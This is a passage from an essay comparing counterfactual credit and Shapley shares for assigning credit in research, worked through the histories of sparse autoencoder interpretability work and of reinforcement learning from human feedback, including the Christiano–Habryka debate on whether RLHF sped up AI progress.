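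Manheim gave a case meant to show the weakness of counterfactual reasoning. If a vaccine is worth only three times the cost of an attempt, a 12.5% chance of making the difference is worth 0.375 of the cost, so no team using counterfactual reasoning would start. Teams using the Shapley share would not start either, because the share, before costs, is worth only 0.875 of the cost. The best plan is for exactly one team to try, with an expected return of 1.5 times its cost. To follow that plan, each team would need to know what the others were going to do, and neither measure provides that information.

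Manheim first called the Shapley value the indisputably correct way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate, but after further discussion he conceded that it was "the wrong tool" for choosing what to fund. He still thought it unhelpful just to tell people to model counterfactuals better, since they often don't know how others will respond. Funders who each wait for someone else to pay can easily leave good work undone.

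*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends counterfactual reasoning against a similar charge. Suppose each of the four people in the Second Rescue Mission could instead save fifty others alone, so that they save 100 people together but 200 separately. If one person's refusal to join would lead the other three to go their own ways, refusing saves an extra hundred lives and is the right choice under counterfactual reasoning. If the other three will go to the platform whatever happens, joining them is best. Parfit added that someone in this position should also ask whether they could persuade the others to change their plans.

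### Credit and choice

The 2026 post criticises the philosopher Leif Wenar for asking whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a child, given that others invented the bed net and the child's mother chose to use it. A reader replied that Wenar was asking how to divide credit, while Parfit was asking how to choose an act. Someone can accept a quarter of the credit for a rescue and still believe they had to join it.

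Shapley shares divide credit without double counting. A training programme, a funder and a laboratory might each truthfully report that the same 100 units of research would not have happened without them. A donor who added up the reports would count 300 units. Shapley shares would add up to the 100 that exist, as long as all three used the same list of contributors.

That condition has a large effect on the shares. If the laboratory in the original example needs an outside funder, and the funder is counted as a fourth contributor, Ana's share falls from 20 units to about 10.8 and Ben's from 15 to 7.5. The laboratory and the funder get about 40.8 each, so together they get nearly 82, compared with 65 for the laboratory alone before. The research hasn't changed, and Ana's counterfactual credit is still 10. Sempere recognised this problem and noted that organisations could gain credit by splitting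 into parts.

The list also has to leave some things out. The 2026 post asks why a donor should earn less credit for paying a person to deliver medicine than for paying a robot. Sempere similarly wished for a method that did not have to distinguish between Newton and the apple that supposedly inspired him.

Shapley shares also don't measure effort. In one of Sempere's examples, someone hears about a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work, and tells an altruist, who supplies all the money and work. If both people were necessary, they get equal shares. Sempere wanted a method that gave more credit to a person who paid half the money and did half the work. The 2020 post also distinguishes between using shares to coordinate, reward, punish, create incentives and divide credit, and describes them as imperfect for the social uses.

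Counterfactual credit measures how much would be lost without a researcher, allowing for how others would respond. Ana should use it to choose a job, and a laboratory should use it to decide how hard to try to keep her. A Shapley share divides a joint result among everyone who contributed or could have. It suits a funder who wants to split a reward, provided the funder is willing to pay Ben for having been available. A prize for the work itself would go to Ana and the laboratory, not to Ben.

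## Who gets credit for alignment results that others nearly reached?

Whether someone else would fill a researcher's post is a separate question from whether someone else would make her discoveries. If Ana declined a job at a laboratory and Ben took it, he might do good work there for years and never find the method she would have found. But a university group might publish the same method a few months after she would have, and everyone could then use it. Even if the laboratory could hire nobody else and lost all of Ana's work, the field might lose only those few months.

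Ana may therefore add less to the field than her 100 units. Suppose 60 of them come from one result, and half of that result's value would exist anyway because another group would soon publish it. Her work then adds 40 + 30 = 70 units. If Ben would produce 90 units that nobody else was going to produce, he adds 20 more than Ana, even though she produces 10 more.

### The value of finding something sooner

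If someone else would eventually have made a discovery, the discoverer's counterfactual credit is the benefit of having it sooner. Suppose Ana finds a method that adds 40 units a year to the field's output, and another group would have found it six months later. Her credit is 40 × 0.5 = 20 units, however widely people use the method later.

The delay is usually uncertain, and a small chance of a long one can matter most. If there is an 80% chance that the other group would take six months and a 20% chance that the field would wait five years, her expected credit is:

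0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200 = 56

The 20% chance of a five-year wait accounts for 40 of her 56 units of credit. But if a better method would replace this one after two years, a five-year wait would mean losing only 80 units, and her credit would fall to 32.

Ana's credit is larger if later discoveries depend on this one. Suppose the field makes one such discovery a year, each needs the one before, and each adds 40 units a year. Finding one six months early brings all the later ones forward by six months, so the field gains 20 units every year instead of once. Her credit also rises if the other group hears of her result in time to work on something else. But an early result is worth little if nobody can use it until later.

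### How often is somebody else close?

Scientists have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the early 1960s that this is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries with a single discoverer would have had several if rivals had not dropped their work when they saw the result in print. If he was right, the absence of a second paper is weak evidence that nobody else was close. But a list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made.

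In 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked for examples of discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He reasoned that researchers who want a high counterfactual impact should learn from these cases. His suggestions included Claude Shannon's information theory. The closest earlier work he knew of was about 20 years older and had none of the core ideas. He also suggested special relativity, a weaker example because Einstein later wrote that the theory had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

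One respondent objected that such cases are hard to verify. Once a discovery is famous, rivals stop looking for it, so nobody learns how long they would have taken. The exception is a discovery that people ignore for a long time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and hardly anyone took notice until several scientists rediscovered them around 1900. The gap suggests that Mendel was far ahead of others, but he seems to have made little difference, because the field went without his laws for decades and then rediscovered them without him.

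A discovery can pass this test and still matter if later researchers learn it from the original. Évariste Galois died in 1832, and his main work on equations first appeared in print in 1846. Nobody else seems to have reached his ideas in those 14 years, and mathematicians then built group theory on them.

Alignment research is too young to have gaps of this length, so the best evidence comes from groups that worked on the same problem at the same time, and from what the researchers have written about each other's work.

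### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers would like to understand a language model by interpreting the activity of its neurons, but one neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons, and spreads each feature over many of them.

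A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to separate the features in a model's internal activity. It learns to reconstruct that activity as a combination of features from a large set. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at a time.

Anthropic proposed this general approach in September 2022, as one of three ways to find hidden features. That December, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) reported early results from the AI company Conjecture. The researchers built artificial data from known features and found that a very simple sparse autoencoder recovered those features. Their results on a real language model were inconclusive.

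Two groups then got the method to work on real language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published first, in September 2023, with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The five authors worked largely outside the big companies, with support from groups such as the nonprofit EleutherAI and the MATS programme. They studied models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. In an automated test, the features they found were easier to interpret than neurons, though the advantage nearly vanished in the last layer.

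Anthropic published its own paper, with 24 authors, on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues used a tiny model with one layer and 512 neurons, but trained the autoencoder on 8 billion data points, at least 160 times as many as the outside group used. They extracted thousands of features and examined several in great detail.

The two projects ran in parallel but were not independent. Bricken had commented on the Conjecture report before it came out, and Lee Sharkey, its first author, supervised the outside group. That group thanked Anthropic's Adam Jermyn for feedback, and Anthropic thanked four of the group's members. Bricken and colleagues also wrote that Sharkey's team deserved credit for focusing on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches.

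Sharkey later estimated in a comment on the Conjecture report that it had probably put this line of research between 0.1 and 4 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. There is evidence for both ends of this range. Bricken had co-written a 2022 paper showing that a related kind of autoencoder learns sparse features, so he might soon have tried the method anyway. But Sharkey and his colleagues had been surprised that something so simple worked, as had others they talked to who were studying the same problem.

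### Dividing the credit for sparse autoencoders

The figures in this example are assumptions, chosen only to show how the two measures treat such a case. Suppose the two papers together were worth 120 units in the year after they appeared:

- 60 units came from the shared finding that the method works on language models, which either paper would have established alone.
- 20 units came from results that only the outside group had.
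- 40 units came from results that only Anthropic had.

Suppose also that without the Conjecture report, both papers would have appeared three months later and a quarter of that year's value would have been lost. The report has no value if neither paper follows.

| | Counterfactual credit | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture report | 30 | 17.5 |
| Outside group | 20 | 42.5 |
| Anthropic | 40 | 60 |
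| Sum | 90 | 120 |

The outside group's share is more than twice its counterfactual credit, because Anthropic would have established the shared finding anyway. The Conjecture report's counterfactual credit is larger than its share, because the report sped up both papers but would have been useful only if at least one of them was written.

Credit here also depends on how the contributors are listed. Sharkey co-wrote both the Conjecture report and the outside group's paper. If the two teams count as one contributor, their share is 62.5 units and Anthropic's is 57.5. Their counterfactual credit is then 45, compared with 50 when they are counted separately.

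All of this credit would shrink if sparse autoencoders turned out to be less useful than people thought in 2023, and recent evidence is mixed. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders often shrinks or disappears when they are compared with simpler methods. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a simpler method scored 84.5 and sparse autoencoders scored 42.3. However, the two methods were applied to different layers, so the autoencoder itself may not explain the whole gap.

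More fundamentally, high scores on standard quality measures don't prove that the features reveal what a model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores are broadly similar for trained models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. That finding weakens the 2023 evidence from automated tests, though both groups also showed that changing particular features had predictable effects on a model's output.

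Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the features can still help researchers explore a model when they don't know in advance what to look for. If that is the method's main use, it may be worth much less than people hoped in 2023. Halving its value would halve every figure in the table. If the method drew people away from better research, having it three months earlier could have done harm.

### What outsiders can see

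It is fairly easy to judge how soon someone else could have done the outside group's work. Cunningham and colleagues named their funders and the company that donated computing, published their code, and reported that a typical training run took under an hour on one graphics processor. Many university groups could have afforded the same experiments.

Individual replaceability is harder to judge at Anthropic, even though its paper has an unusually detailed statement of who did what. Bricken first implemented sparse autoencoders there and argued for them, and he and Adly Templeton did most of the work of refining them. Brian Chen's experiments persuaded colleagues to give up on a rival approach. But several other team members had also experimented with sparse autoencoders on small problems. The statement can't show how soon one of them would have pursued the method without Bricken, or what he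 and Templeton would have worked on instead.

Outsiders may not know that a company is working on a problem. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a June 2023 post by outside researchers who had to write their own code because Conjecture's was proprietary, mentions that Bricken had already replicated the result at Anthropic. Anthropic's paper came out four months after the post. Anyone who counted only published papers that summer would have missed Bricken's work and overestimated how long the field would wait for the result if the outside group stopped.

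Bylines are also a poor guide to credit. The 2023 version of the outside group's paper lists Hoagy Cunningham first and marks three authors as equal contributors. The conference version (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) lists Robert Huben first.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, so RLHF's early developers may have both helped safety research and sped up the development of dangerous AI.

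In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) gave his own account of who did what. He first wrote about RLHF in 2015 and joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He considered starting with artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The first project succeeded, and DeepMind researchers co-wrote the resulting paper. Alec Radford then helped him try the technique on language models, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up.

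Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, built a larger team that got RLHF working on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the technique until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the work of applying it. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released.

Much of this would be hard to learn from publications. For example, the failed prototype shows that the step from the 2017 paper to language models was not obvious, which affects any estimate of how long others would have taken. But the account comes from someone whose own impact is in dispute, and outsiders can't check what other teams at OpenAI would have done.

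Christiano thought RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". Doing it early let researchers move on to harder problems, such as training models on tasks that people can't easily judge, but he conceded that this benefit had been smaller than he hoped. Most of the follow-up methods did not work well even on models as large as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and seemed to start working only later. He had expected some of them to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. Researchers could therefore have worked on other approaches while they waited for somebody else to develop RLHF.

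In a footnote he added much later, Christiano estimated the harm from his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He made what he called a wild guess that it might have sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

### Would somebody else have done it?

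Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where the post appeared, thought the harm was much greater. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of its impact. He also doubted that others would have done the same work in time. Among the other companies focused on making AI more capable, only Anthropic had its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

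Christiano replied in the comments on his post that replaceability was "a huge correction term". He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, so he was not independent of the people whose impact they were discussing. Better evidence would be a team that had developed RLHF without any link to Christiano.

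Christiano and Habryka found that they disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared assumptions. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2% to 5%, and guessed that without its release powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks. These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so they can't be compared directly with the few days that Christiano attributed to his own work.

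Habryka soon pointed to an apparent test, the Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which Microsoft released in February 2023. It behaved so erratically that he considered it commercially unviable. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka argued that, if so, the best alternative to RLHF was much worse. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, since some earlier models without RLHF did not repeat themselves the way it did. Even a fair test would show only how useful RLHF was, not how soon someone else would have developed it.

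Christiano also objected that if so many events each had an effect this large, their effects would add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment. Two replies showed why this need not be a mistake. One was that counterfactual credit need not add up to the total. The other was that for independent causes, the squares of the effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

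### Christiano's credit under each view

An example with assumed numbers shows how heavily credit depends on whether another team would have produced the same result. Suppose that having RLHF ready for language models by 2020 was worth 100 units and required both Christiano and Irving's team. If either had been missing, a later developer would have produced it alone after a delay, when it would have been worth 80 units.

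| | Counterfactual credit | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 20 | 23.3 |
| Irving's team | 20 | 23.3 |
| Later developer | 0 | 53.3 |

The later developer gets more than half of the credit without having done the work, for the same reason that Ben got a share of the credit for the laboratory's research. If no later developer existed, Christiano's counterfactual credit would rise from 20 to 100, and his share from 23.3 to 50. By either measure, his credit depends heavily on how replaceable the result was.

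These figures leave out the harm from faster AI progress, which could make the total negative. Suppose early RLHF led to 60 extra units of useful safety research but did 10 units of harm for each week it brought powerful AI closer. If it brought powerful AI only half a week closer, the net benefit would be 55 units. If RLHF accounted for half of Habryka's eight to 16 weeks, the harm would be 40 to 80 units, and the net result would be between a gain of 20 and a loss of 20.
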